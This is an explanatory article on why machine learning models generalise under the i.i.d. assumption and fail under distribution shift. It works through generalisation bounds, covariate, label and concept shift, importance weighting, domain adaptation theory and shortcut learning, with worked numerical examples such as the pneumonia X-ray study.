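# Why machine learning generalises within a task and fails under distribution shift: the i.i.d. assumption and the arguments of Chollet and Schölkopf

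## What the i.i.d. assumption says and what it guarantees

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn rules from examples instead of following rules written by a person. People want these programs to generalise, which means giving right answers on cases that were not among their examples. Most of the theory about when this happens, and most testing practice, assumes that the training examples and the later cases are independent draws from one unchanging source. This is called the i.i.d. assumption, short for "independent and identically distributed". Under this assumption, statisticians can prove that a good test score predicts good accuracy later. The proof no longer applies when the source changes, which researchers call distribution shift, and accuracy often drops.

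Two explanations of that drop have drawn much attention. François Chollet, an AI researcher, holds that deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) generalises only near its training data. Bernhard Schölkopf, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, holds that i.i.d. data lack the causal information needed to generalise further. Both arguments start from what the i.i.d. assumption guarantees, most of which can be derived with elementary probability.

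### Learning to read digits

The MNIST dataset, for example, contains scans of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each scan is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels (the input, X) paired with the correct digit (the label, Y). Learning from labelled pairs like these is called supervised learning.

The pairs are drawn from a joint distribution P(X,Y), which gives the probability of each combination of image and digit. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) split this distribution into how often each input occurs and how likely each label is given the input. The same hasty stroke can be one person's 1 and another person's 7, so even the best possible digit classifier makes some mistakes. P is unknown, and the learner has only a sample from it.

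A loss function ℓ scores each prediction; for digits, a right answer costs 0 and a wrong one costs 1. The risk of a model h is its average loss over P,

$$R(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(h(X),Y)],$$

which with this loss is simply the probability of misreading the next digit. The empirical risk is the same average over a sample of m examples:

$$\hat R(h)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell(h(x_i),y_i).$$

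Empirical risk minimisation means choosing, from a class H of candidate models, one with the lowest empirical risk on the training set. For a neural network, H contains every function that the network can express with some setting of its numerical weights. Training searches H by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss on a few training examples.

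Low empirical risk on the training set does not by itself show that a program will do well on new examples. A program that stored all 60,000 training images and answered "0" to everything else would have an empirical risk of zero, but would misread about nine in ten new digits. Researchers therefore also measure error on a test set, whose examples play no part in training. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces what may be the first such split to Woody Bledsoe. Around 1960, he trained on letters and digits from 40 writers, tested on those from another ten, and got an error rate of about 60%.

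### The two halves of the assumption

"Identically distributed" means that every case, in training, in testing and afterwards, comes from the same distribution P. The data from which MNIST derives broke this condition. The training digits came from two thousand employees of the US Census Bureau and the test digits from five hundred high school students, so a test score reflected both how well a model had learned and how much the students' handwriting differed from the employees'.

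"Independent" means that, given P, one case carries no information about another. Suppose one person writes forty digits in the same slanted hand. Each digit, taken alone, may be a fair draw from P. But a model that misreads the first is likely to misread many of the rest, so the forty digits provide much less evidence than forty independent ones would.

In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) class the i.i.d. assumption as a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. They are right, and what follows depends on both of its parts, independence and identical distribution.

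### Why a test score predicts accuracy

Fix a model h before anyone draws the test set. For each of the n test images, write down 1 if h misreads it and 0 if not. Because the image comes from P, the chance of a 1 is exactly the risk R(h). The average of the n numbers, which is the test error, therefore has R(h) as its expected value. Because the images are independent, lucky and unlucky draws tend to cancel. Hoeffding's inequality puts a number on how well they cancel:

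$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat R(h)-R(h)|>\varepsilon\,\big]\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving gives a margin of

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(ln 40 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136, so with 95% confidence the measured and true accuracy differ by at most about 1.4 percentage points. If a model scores 98% on the MNIST test set, its true accuracy is between 96.6% and 99.4% at that confidence level, as long as new digits come from the same P. Halving the margin requires four times as many test images.

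Dependence between the images would widen the margin considerably. If the 10,000 images came from 250 people who wrote forty digits each, and the model got each person's digits either all right or all wrong, the effective n would be 250 and the margin would be 8.6 points.

### Choosing from many models

The calculation does not carry over to the training set, because there the model depends on the sample. If a thousand people each toss a fair coin ten times, it is more likely than not that somebody gets ten heads, and picking that person out afterwards shows nothing about the coin. Training picks out the model with the best score in the same way. The remedy is a bound that holds for every candidate at once. The probability that at least one of |H| models has a misleading score is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David derive for a finite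 class,

$$\Pr\big[\,\exists h\in H:\ |\hat R(h)-R(h)|>\varepsilon\,\big]\le 2|H|\,e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

With enough examples, it is very unlikely that any model in the class performs much better or worse on the sample than on the underlying distribution. This property, called uniform convergence, justifies empirical risk minimisation, because the model with the lowest empirical risk then has a risk within 2ε of the best in the class. The number of examples needed for a given margin ε grows only logarithmically with the number of models. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 2.3 percentage points for a thousand models and 3.0 for a million.

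Infinite classes need a different measure of size. For two-label problems, that measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Uniform convergence holds exactly when the VC dimension is finite, and the smaller it is, the tighter the bound.

Reusing a test set causes the same problem in a worse form. The union argument assumes that the list of models is fixed in advance, but in practice researchers look at one model's score and design the next accordingly. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives the tuning of training settings and the ImageNet image-recognition contest as typical cases. In an example from *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, k models guess at random between two labels, and those that happen to get more than half of the n test cases right are combined by majority vote. The combined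 model's true accuracy is still 50%, but its measured accuracy is higher by an amount of order √(k/n), compared with √((log k)/n) for a list fixed in advance. For a thousand models and 10,000 test cases, these are 0.32 and 0.03, ignoring constant factors. Testing on fresh data from the same source restores the guarantee. For MNIST, *Cold Case* (2019) reconstructed 50,000 test digits that the dataset's creators had made but left out of the standard test set.

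### Deep networks and random labels

For deep networks, the uniform bound is often too loose to be useful. A network with 1,649,402 weights is small by current standards. If each weight occupies 32 bits, the class of such networks is finite, and for 50,000 training images the formula gives a margin of about 19. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is "vacuous", meaning that it rules out no possible error rate. Reducing the margin below 1 would require more than 18 million images.

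In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment that largely rules out the argument that training only ever reaches a small, well-behaved part of this enormous class, and that counting this part would give a sensible bound. They took CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, and gave every photograph a random label. They left the networks, the optimiser and its settings unchanged.

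| Small Inception network on CIFAR10, no regularisation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random labels | 100% | 9.78% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy. Regularisation means techniques, such as a penalty on large weights, that discourage complicated solutions. The network with 1,649,402 weights fitted random labels perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Networks also fitted images made entirely of random pixels.

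A uniform capacity bound has to hold for every distribution, including one that gives photographs random labels. On that distribution the gap between training and test accuracy was 90 points, so any bound that covers whatever training can reach at this sample size must allow a gap that large. Because the bound depends on the function class and not on the labels, it allows the same 90 points when the labels are true, where the actual gap was about 14. Rademacher complexity, a finer measure, has the same problem because it is defined as a class's average ability to match random labels. Regularisation helps but leaves most of the success unexplained. With the true labels, adding random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights raised test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%.

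Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the theorems still hold. These networks do not meet the theorems' conditions, and a model can generalise well without a guarantee that it will.

Much of the later work studies which of the many perfect fits training selects. For linear models with more features than examples, stochastic gradient descent started from zero converges to the fit with the smallest weights. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues described "double descent": as models grow, test error falls, rises near the size at which they can just fit all the training data, and then falls again. Many researchers conclude that training is inherently biased towards simple functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem links the simplicity of an individual model to generalisation, as one does for the capacity of a class. Proving such a link would require an assumption beyond i.i.d. sampling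 about which distributions occur in practice. Zhang and colleagues had already found that smaller weights do not always mean lower test error. On MNIST, one preprocessing step raised the norm of the smallest-weight solution from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error.

Other researchers try to tighten the bounds themselves. PAC-Bayes bounds start from a prior, a weighting of the possible models, and grow with the distance between that prior and the result of training. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that standard versions are often vacuous for large language models and turns to more informative priors. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the features active inside a language model, about ten thousand, instead of its weights. For GPT-2 Small, an old and modest language model, this gives a bound of 14.84 bits of loss, compared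 with 15.62 for uniform guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. With 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, the bound rises to 20.11, which is worse than guessing and therefore vacuous. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60, compared with 17.97 for guessing. The bounds below the guessing level are real guarantees, but they guarantee only that the models do better than guessing, which was not in doubt.

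The test-set calculation still holds. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives it for networks from Hoeffding's inequality, and the result does not depend on the size of the model. A network with a billion weights has the same 1.4-point margin of error as a straight line. Researchers still cannot explain, before testing a network, why it should do well.

### Making data i.i.d.

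In *Causality for Machine Learning*, Schölkopf (2019) attributes machine learning's successes to large datasets, high-capacity models, fast computers and the i.i.d. character of the problems, which he says people often ignore. Often the data are i.i.d. because someone made them so. MNIST was built by pooling digits written by Census employees and students, reshuffling them and splitting them into new training and test sets, so that both sets came from the same population. Most practitioners do something similar when they randomly split a dataset in two. They also shuffle the order of the training examples so that a run of similar ones does not pull the weights in one direction.

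Schölkopf's other example is experience replay, which DeepMind used in 2015 in reinforcement learning, where a program (the "agent") learns from the rewards that follow its actions. In a video game, each frame is nearly a copy of the one before, so an agent that trained on frames in order would get long runs of nearly identical examples. With experience replay, the agent stores its observations and later trains on them in shuffled order, so that neighbouring examples come from different moments of play. This weakens the dependence between them. The distribution still changes, because an agent that plays better reaches new parts of the game, so *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) describes the result as only approximately i.i.d.

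### How far the guarantee reaches

The guarantee is strong within its limits because it holds for every P, however complicated, and can be used without knowing P. For i.i.d. data, some algorithms, including nearest-neighbour classifiers, have a risk that converges to the lowest achievable as the amount of data grows. Schölkopf therefore finds it unsurprising that machines match or surpass people on such problems when given enough data.

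But the guarantee applies only to average accuracy, so a digit reader with 98% accuracy might misread every digit from one writer in fifty. On the Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census, a standard model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 is right about 85% of the time overall, 91% of the time for Black people and nearly 93% for women, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*. A margin of 1.4 points around the overall figure would not include the figure for either group.

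The risk is also an average over P only. If the next digits come from another distribution Q, say from doctors filling in prescriptions, the test error still estimates the risk under P as accurately as before. The derivation doesn't cover the risk under Q, which could be anything from 0 to 1 without some assumption that connects Q to P.

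## Kinds of distribution shift, and what can be guaranteed under each

Since any guarantee for a new distribution Q needs an assumption that connects Q to P, researchers classify shifts by what changes and what stays fixed. There are two ways to split a joint distribution into factors:

$$P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)=P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y).$$

The previous section used the first split, into input frequencies P(X) and label probabilities P(Y|X). The second split is into P(Y), how common each label is, and P(X|Y), what inputs with that label look like.

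### Covariate, label and concept shift

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict lung cancer from age and smoking history, and a clinic in a retirement town adopts it. The clinic's patients are older, but a 70-year-old heavy smoker has the same chance of cancer in both places.

In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a model that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays. In August it flags 0.1% of patients, and by January it flags 5%. Pneumonia has become more common, but it still looks the same on an X-ray.

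In concept shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes. A spam filter trained by someone who hates newsletters will misfile them for someone who subscribes to them, even if both people receive identical messages.

Researchers don't use these names consistently. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found that Cieslak and Chawla had used "covariate shift" for a change in P(Y|X), the opposite of the usual meaning. Moreno-Torres and colleagues propose defining the terms by causal direction, so that covariate shift occurs only where the inputs cause the label, as when a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift only where the label causes the inputs, as when a disease causes symptoms. Their example of a harmful covariate shift is mistaken, because it has the best decision boundary moving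 while P(Y|X) stays fixed, and the boundary depends only on P(Y|X).

Both factors can also change together. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought such shifts were rarer than the other kinds and impossible to solve at the time. It is hard to believe that they are rare, since doctors filling in prescriptions, for example, use digits in different proportions from census employees and also write them differently.

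### Label shift in numbers

A medical test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is positive for 90% of sick people and negative for 90% of healthy people. Label shift doesn't change either figure, because both depend only on P(X|Y). It does change the positive predictive value, the share of people testing positive who are sick, because that depends on P(Y|X).

| Per 1,000 people | 50% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
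|---|---|---|
| Sick, with a positive test | 450 | 45 |
| Healthy, with a positive test | 50 | 95 |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 32% |

The test is right for 90% of people in both columns, so overall accuracy doesn't reveal a problem. But at 5% prevalence, declaring everyone healthy without testing would be right for 95% of people.

If the clinic knows the new prevalence, it can correct the prediction with a simple calculation. At 50% prevalence, the odds that a positive patient is sick are 9 to 1. Multiplying them by the new odds of disease, 5 to 95, gives 0.47 to 1, or a 32% probability. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (Cho, 2024) applies the same correction to a neural network that diagnoses COVID-19. A network trained in the winter of 2021, when the disease was rampant, would overestimate the probability of disease in 2024. In a standard classifier,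 one additive term per class can represent how common the class is, so an engineer can replace that term and keep the rest. If the new figure comes from a small survey, Cho suggests averaging it with the old one.

The clinic can work out the new prevalence without diagnosing anyone. Suppose 14% of its patients test positive. Under label shift, the prevalence π must satisfy 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.14, so π is 5%. Lipton and colleagues extend this calculation to any number of classes and any classifier, and prove that the estimate converges to the true proportions as the samples grow. Epidemiologists had anticipated the estimator in 1966. The estimator requires that every class in the target population also appears in training, and that the classifier can tell the classes apart. A test with 50% sensitivity and 50% specificity would be positive for half the patients at any prevalence, so its results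 would carry no information about prevalence.

The calculation also assumes label shift, which the clinic's data cannot confirm. If the shift is instead covariate shift, with the test result as the only input, then 90% of positives and 10% of negatives are sick, as in the training data, and the prevalence is 0.14 × 0.9 + 0.86 × 0.1, or 21%. The same 14% of positive tests is therefore consistent with a prevalence of either 5% or 21%. More generally, Tasche (2023) points out that joint distributions with the same distribution of inputs are indistinguishable without labels, so estimating the new class frequencies requires restricting the possible joint distributions beforehand.

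The clinic has to know how its patients came to be there to choose between the two figures. If the disease has become less common in the town, 5% is right. If another hospital chose whom to refer using only their test results, 21% is right, because selecting patients this way leaves P(Y|X) unchanged.

### Rare inputs, absent inputs and importance weighting

Under covariate shift, the best answer for each input stays the same, but accuracy can still fall if a model's errors cluster on inputs that were rare in training. Say the cancer model is wrong about 2% of patients under 50 and 20% of older ones. Its error rate is 3.8% in the hospital, where 10% of patients are older, and 12.8% in the retirement town, where 60% are older.

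Importance weighting, which Shimodaira proposed in 2000, recovers the town's figure from the hospital's records. Each record counts in proportion to how much more common its input is in the target population than in training:

$$R_Q(h)=\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[w(X)\,\ell(h(X),Y)\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}.$$

The formula holds because multiplying by w(x) turns the training frequency of x into its target frequency, and the average loss at x is the same in both populations. Here an older patient gets a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6 and a younger one 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44. The weighted error is 0.9 × 0.44 × 2% + 0.1 × 6 × 20%, which is 12.8%, as required. Training can use the same weights, so that errors on older patients, who make up most of the target population, count for more.

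Large weights make the estimate less precise. Of 10,000 hospital records, the 1,000 from older patients carry 60% of the total weight, so the estimate depends heavily on them. A common rule of thumb divides the sample size by the average squared weight, which is about 3.8 here. By this rule, the 10,000 records give about as precise an estimate as roughly 2,600 records from the town itself.

If the hospital never treated anyone over 50, p_train(x) is zero for older patients and the weight is undefined. Reweighting the younger patients' records cannot reveal the model's error on older patients, who make up 60% of the town's patients. That error could be anything from 0 to 100%, and the hospital's data would look the same.

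A distribution's support is the set of inputs it can produce. Writers use "out-of-distribution" both for inputs that are rare in training and for inputs outside the training distribution's support. If one scan in a thousand shows a 7 with a bar through it, 60,000 training scans will contain about sixty of them, and a larger sample will contain more. If the training distribution cannot produce a barred 7, collecting more data from it will not add any. But a very rare input will probably be missing from a finite sample too. If one scan in ten million has a barred 7, the chance that 60,000 scans include none is over 99%.

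### A bound on the target error

Importance weighting treats every input separately, so what happens at one input tells nothing about another. One can also assume that a single fairly simple rule works across both distributions, which allows some conclusions about inputs outside the training support. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived the standard bound of this type. For problems with two labels and every model h in a class H,

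$$R_Q(h)\;\le\;R_P(h)+\tfrac12\,d(P,Q)+\lambda,$$

apart from a further term for estimating d from finite samples.

R_P(h) is the source error, the error on the distribution that supplied the training data. An ordinary test set measures it.

The divergence d(P,Q) measures how much the rate at which two models in H disagree can differ between source and target inputs. It is twice the largest such difference over all pairs of models in H. If every pair disagrees equally often on source and target inputs, d is zero, even if the supports of P and Q do not overlap. Estimating d requires only unlabelled inputs. Researchers train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and the better it does, the larger the estimate.

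The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors of the best joint predictor, the model h* in H for which that sum is smallest. If λ is large, no model in the class does well on both distributions, and low source error is weak evidence of low target error.

The bound follows from three inequalities. The target error of h is at most h*'s target error plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target inputs. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on source inputs by at most ½d. On source inputs, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors.

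Nobody can compute λ without target labels, because it includes the target error of h*. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would have no need to adapt a model from elsewhere. In their experiments, which classified product reviews as positive or negative, they treated λ as negligible, arguing that a classifier that gives positive weight to positive words and negative weight to negative ones should work for any product. This is plausible for "terrible" but less so for "predictable", which is a complaint about a novel but could be praise for a shoe's sizing.

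The experiments used clothing reviews as the target. With reviews of books or DVDs as the source, the divergence alone was well above ½, the error rate of guessing between two labels, so the bound put no useful limit on the error. It did correctly predict that more distant sources would give higher errors. A small number of labelled target examples helped, and once there were enough of them, adding any amount of source data no longer helped.

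For deep networks, the bound has the same weakness as the uniform bounds in the previous section. A class that can fit random labels can also perfectly separate any two samples of distinct images. The estimated d is then 2, its maximum, so the bound exceeds 1.

### Two worlds with the same training data

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm can do without λ. They construct two worlds that a learning algorithm cannot tell apart.

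In a small version of their construction, the inputs are hundredths between 0 and 1. Training inputs come from the odd hundredths (0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 0.99), and all have the label 0. Target inputs come from the even hundredths (0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 1.00), and the algorithm can receive any number of these, without labels. Every target label is 1 in world A and 0 in world B.

The algorithm gets the same data in both worlds, so it produces the same model. At each target input, the model's answer is right in exactly one of the worlds. Its target error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. This holds for any algorithm and any amount of data. An algorithm that chooses its answers at random does no better, because its expected error rates also add up to 100%.

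Both worlds satisfy covariate shift, because no input appears in both the training and target data, so none can change its label. The training and target inputs are also very similar. If H consists of threshold rules, which answer 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it, ½d is 0.02. The worlds differ in λ. It is 0 in world B, where "always answer 0" is right for every input, and 1 in world A. For that rule, the bound on target error is 0.02 in world B and a useless 1.02 in world A. Its actual target error is 0 in world B and 1 in world A.

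Dismissing World A as contrived, because labels rarely alternate from one hundredth to the next, means assuming that nearby inputs tend to have the same label, and that assumption does not come from the training data. Ben-David and colleagues also prove that covariate shift and a small λ are not enough when the divergence is large. A small divergence and a small λ are enough together, and assuming covariate shift as well adds nothing.

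Their result poses a problem for importance weighting, which assumes covariate shift. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the label 1 below 0.7, 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 1 again above 0.9. All target inputs lie above 0.9, and the classifier predicts 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Ordinary training sets the threshold at 0.7, which gets 90% of the source right but predicts 0 for every target input. Importance weighting gives the most weight to the training inputs above 0.9, so the classifier predicts 1 there. This reduces the target error from 100% to 0 if the target labels follow the training labels, but raises it from 0 to 100% if they are reversed. The labelled training data and the unlabelled target data are the same in both cases.

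Cho gives an even simpler example of impossibility, in which the inputs stay the same but every label is reversed. A model that was 98% accurate is then 2% accurate, and one that had learned the original task better would do even worse.

For data such as images, assuming covariate shift rules out very little. With 256 shades of grey, the MNIST grid allows more than 10^1,800 different scans, so hardly any scan appears in both the training and target samples, and almost any target labels are compatible with an unchanged P(Y|X). Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that even under much stronger assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They also find settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are usually easy to collect.

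### What a theory of OOD generalisation must supply

Any theory of OOD generalisation therefore needs an assumption that rules out one of the two worlds, and a reason to believe that assumption. More data from the training distribution cannot replace the assumption. A different network architecture can help only if it builds in such an assumption, for example by favouring rules that treat nearby inputs alike.

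*Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) surveys the assumptions researchers make about how the target distribution differs from the training distribution. Some assume that it lies within a set distance of the training distribution, and train for the worst case within that limit. Cho objects that the choice of distance measure and limit usually has no basis in the problem. Wang and colleagues add that the distributions within such a limit include slightly corrupted images but not common changes of style, such as from photographs to drawings. Other researchers treat the training and target distributions as random draws from a larger population of distributions, or look for features whose relation to the label stays constant. Schölkopf's proposal that interventions change only a few causal mechanisms is also an assumption about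 how distributions shift.

Cho prefers to state directly what can change in the process that generates the data. If training photographs always show the object in the centre, a classifier can fail completely on objects in a corner. An engineer who knows that only the position will vary can remove the problem by shifting the training images at random. However, the engineer has to be right about which changes preserve the label. Wang and colleagues give rotation as a change that preserves the meaning of a handwritten digit. This is true of small rotations, but turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9.

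### When part of the shift is unobserved

Even the right assumption may concern variables that nobody recorded. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) study this problem for language models in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*. Reweighting texts requires first turning them into numbers, and the weights can correct only for differences that those numbers capture. Two collections of comments may differ in who wrote them, which the text may not reveal, or in some point of logic that the numerical representation loses. Statisticians call the resulting error omitted variable bias.

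Their starting point is a "doubly robust" estimate of target performance. It combines importance weights with a second model that predicts the loss, and it is correct if either part is. When both parts lack the same variables, however, both can be wrong. Lin and colleagues adapt a result from econometrics to limit the damage:

$$|\text{bias}|\;\le\;\rho\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu.$$

The data determine σ, the typical error in predicting the loss from the observed variables, and ν, whose square is the average squared importance weight (3.8 in the hospital example). The other three factors describe the omitted variables. C_Y is how much they would improve the prediction of the loss, C_D is how much they would add to the importance weights, and ρ is how strongly those two contributions are correlated. Since nobody has observed the omitted variables, the user has to assume a value for ρC_YC_D. Adding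 the resulting limit to the estimated loss gives a worst-case loss.

The method does not require all relevant variables to be observed, but every combination of text and unrecorded variables found in the target must still be possible in training. It therefore does not help with inputs outside the support of the training distribution.

In one experiment, the source was MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and the targets were two altered versions of it. One version changes surface details such as the numbers, and the other changes the logic needed for a solution. The model tested was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which newer models have since overtaken and whose training data probably included the original problems. The doubly robust estimate was too optimistic for both versions, and more so where the logic had changed. Lin and colleagues then increased the assumed strength of the omitted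 variables until the worst case matched the true score. The worst case gets worse as the assumed strength rises, so a match was inevitable at some point and does not show that the bound could have predicted the true score in advance.

The strength needed for a match was much larger for the problems with altered logic, whichever method represented the text. It was smallest with GPT-4.1's own representations. Most of the simpler representations, including those from the older language model BERT, were almost the same for the original problems and the ones with altered logic, so weights computed from them had almost nothing to correct.

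In other experiments, Lin and colleagues trained models to minimise the worst case directly. For Amazon reviews, with musical instruments as the source and office products as the target, they constructed the label from ten known text features and then hid some of those features at random, a hundred times. Their method's advantage over the doubly robust method grew with the true strength of the hidden features. This confirms the theory under favourable conditions, because they could calculate the right value of ρC_YC_D.

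With real labels, Lin and colleagues had to try a range of values for the assumed strength. One task was to predict how positive a sentence seems to readers. The training sentences were written to be positive and the target sentences to be negative. Another task was to detect hate speech on the social network Gab after training on Reddit. In both, performance rose with the assumed strength, then fell as the training became too pessimistic. The best value was about 0.8 for the sentences and 0.06 for hate speech. The models were linear and used word-list features, so it is unclear whether the same training would help a large language model. Finding the best value also required target labels. When these are unavailable, they suggest hiding some known features, measuring how much that matters, and assuming that the unknown features matter about as much.

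## Why training selects features that fail elsewhere

A model can fail under distribution shift even if its training went perfectly. Training favours the features that most reduce average loss on the training distribution, and those features may not reliably predict the label anywhere else.

### The best classifier for the training distribution

Suppose a collection of photographs contains equal numbers of cows and camels. The animal's shape indicates the right label in 90% of them. In the rest, the animal stands at an odd angle or behind a bush. Most of the cows are on grass and most of the camels are on sand, so the background indicates the right label in 95% of the photographs. The two clues are independent given the label, so both are right in 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, of the photographs. In a new collection from another region, shape is as reliable as before, but the background indicates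 the right label only 20% of the time.

| Per 1,000 photographs | Training collection | New collection |
|---|---|---|
| Both clues right | 855 | 180 |
| Only the background right | 95 | 20 |
| Only the shape right | 45 | 720 |
| Both clues wrong | 5 | 80 |
| Accuracy of following the background | 95% | 20% |
| Accuracy of following the shape | 90% | 90% |

A classifier only has to choose between background and shape when they indicate different labels. In those cases, the background is right 95 times for every 45 times that the shape is right in the training collection. The best possible classifier for this distribution therefore always follows the background, and scores 95% in training but 20% in the new collection. A rule that uses only shape would score 90% in both, but empirical risk minimisation does not select it because its training error is twice that of the background rule.

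More i.i.d. data do not change this. With 100 training photographs, the shape rule has about a 7% chance of scoring higher than the background rule. With 1,000, the chance is below one in 10,000, so a larger sample makes training more likely to select the background rule. A larger network does not help either, because no classifier given these two clues can score higher than the background rule on the training distribution.

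This is concept shift, as described in the previous section. An animal that looks like a cow and stands on sand is a cow 32% of the time in the training collection (45 out of 140) and 97% of the time in the new one (720 out of 740). Importance weighting cannot correct for this change because it assumes P(Y|X) stays the same.

Real photographs contain many more clues, and even weak ones can predict the label well when combined. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) proves that a linear classifier can separate all the training examples by a wide margin using only weak, unreliable features, provided there are enough of them. If 400 independent details of the background each pointed to the right label in 60% of photographs, a majority vote among them would be right more than 99.99% of the time.

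### Shortcuts and overfitting

The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, an association that holds in the training data but not in some settings where people want to use the model. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on i.i.d. test data but fails on out-of-distribution tests. An overfitted rule, such as one that memorises the training images, fails even on i.i.d. test data, so an ordinary test set reveals overfitting but not shortcuts.

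Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned their location. Rules based on shape, or on the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), would also have fitted the training images. The data didn't favour any of these rules over the others, whereas the cow photographs favoured the background.

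The cow example comes from real image classifiers. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks of the late 2010s that failed to recognise cows on a beach, and one that described grazing sheep on a green hillside with no animals. They add that making a dataset much larger rarely removes such correlations. Cows usually stand on grass, so a larger sample from the same source will show the same pattern. Animals take shortcuts too. Rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour were using the smell of the paint.

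### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, documented a medical case using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the scans from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

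Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen chest X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those sources, but only 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-ray, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test set. This worked because Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the scans with pneumonia and the NIH supplied 80% of the scans without it. A network could easily learn this rule, since one trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the scans from both places. Technicians' metal markers revealed the hospital, as did most other parts of the image. When Zech and colleagues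 tested their pneumonia network on each hospital separately, so that the hospital was no longer a clue, its AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

All these scores come from patients the network had not seen in training, so this was not overfitting. Zech and colleagues also varied the strength of the clue by assembling training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with 5% pneumonia overall but different rates at the two hospitals.

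| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on patients from the same two hospitals. It is less certain that the shortcut made the network worse elsewhere, because Indiana had only 39 scans with pneumonia and the differences in the last column could be due to chance. The original network also scored 0.815 in Indiana, no lower than the networks trained on Mount Sinai or the NIH alone, which scored 0.756 and 0.725. The study shows clearly that the shortcut inflated the internal test score, which could mislead a hospital deciding whether to buy the system.

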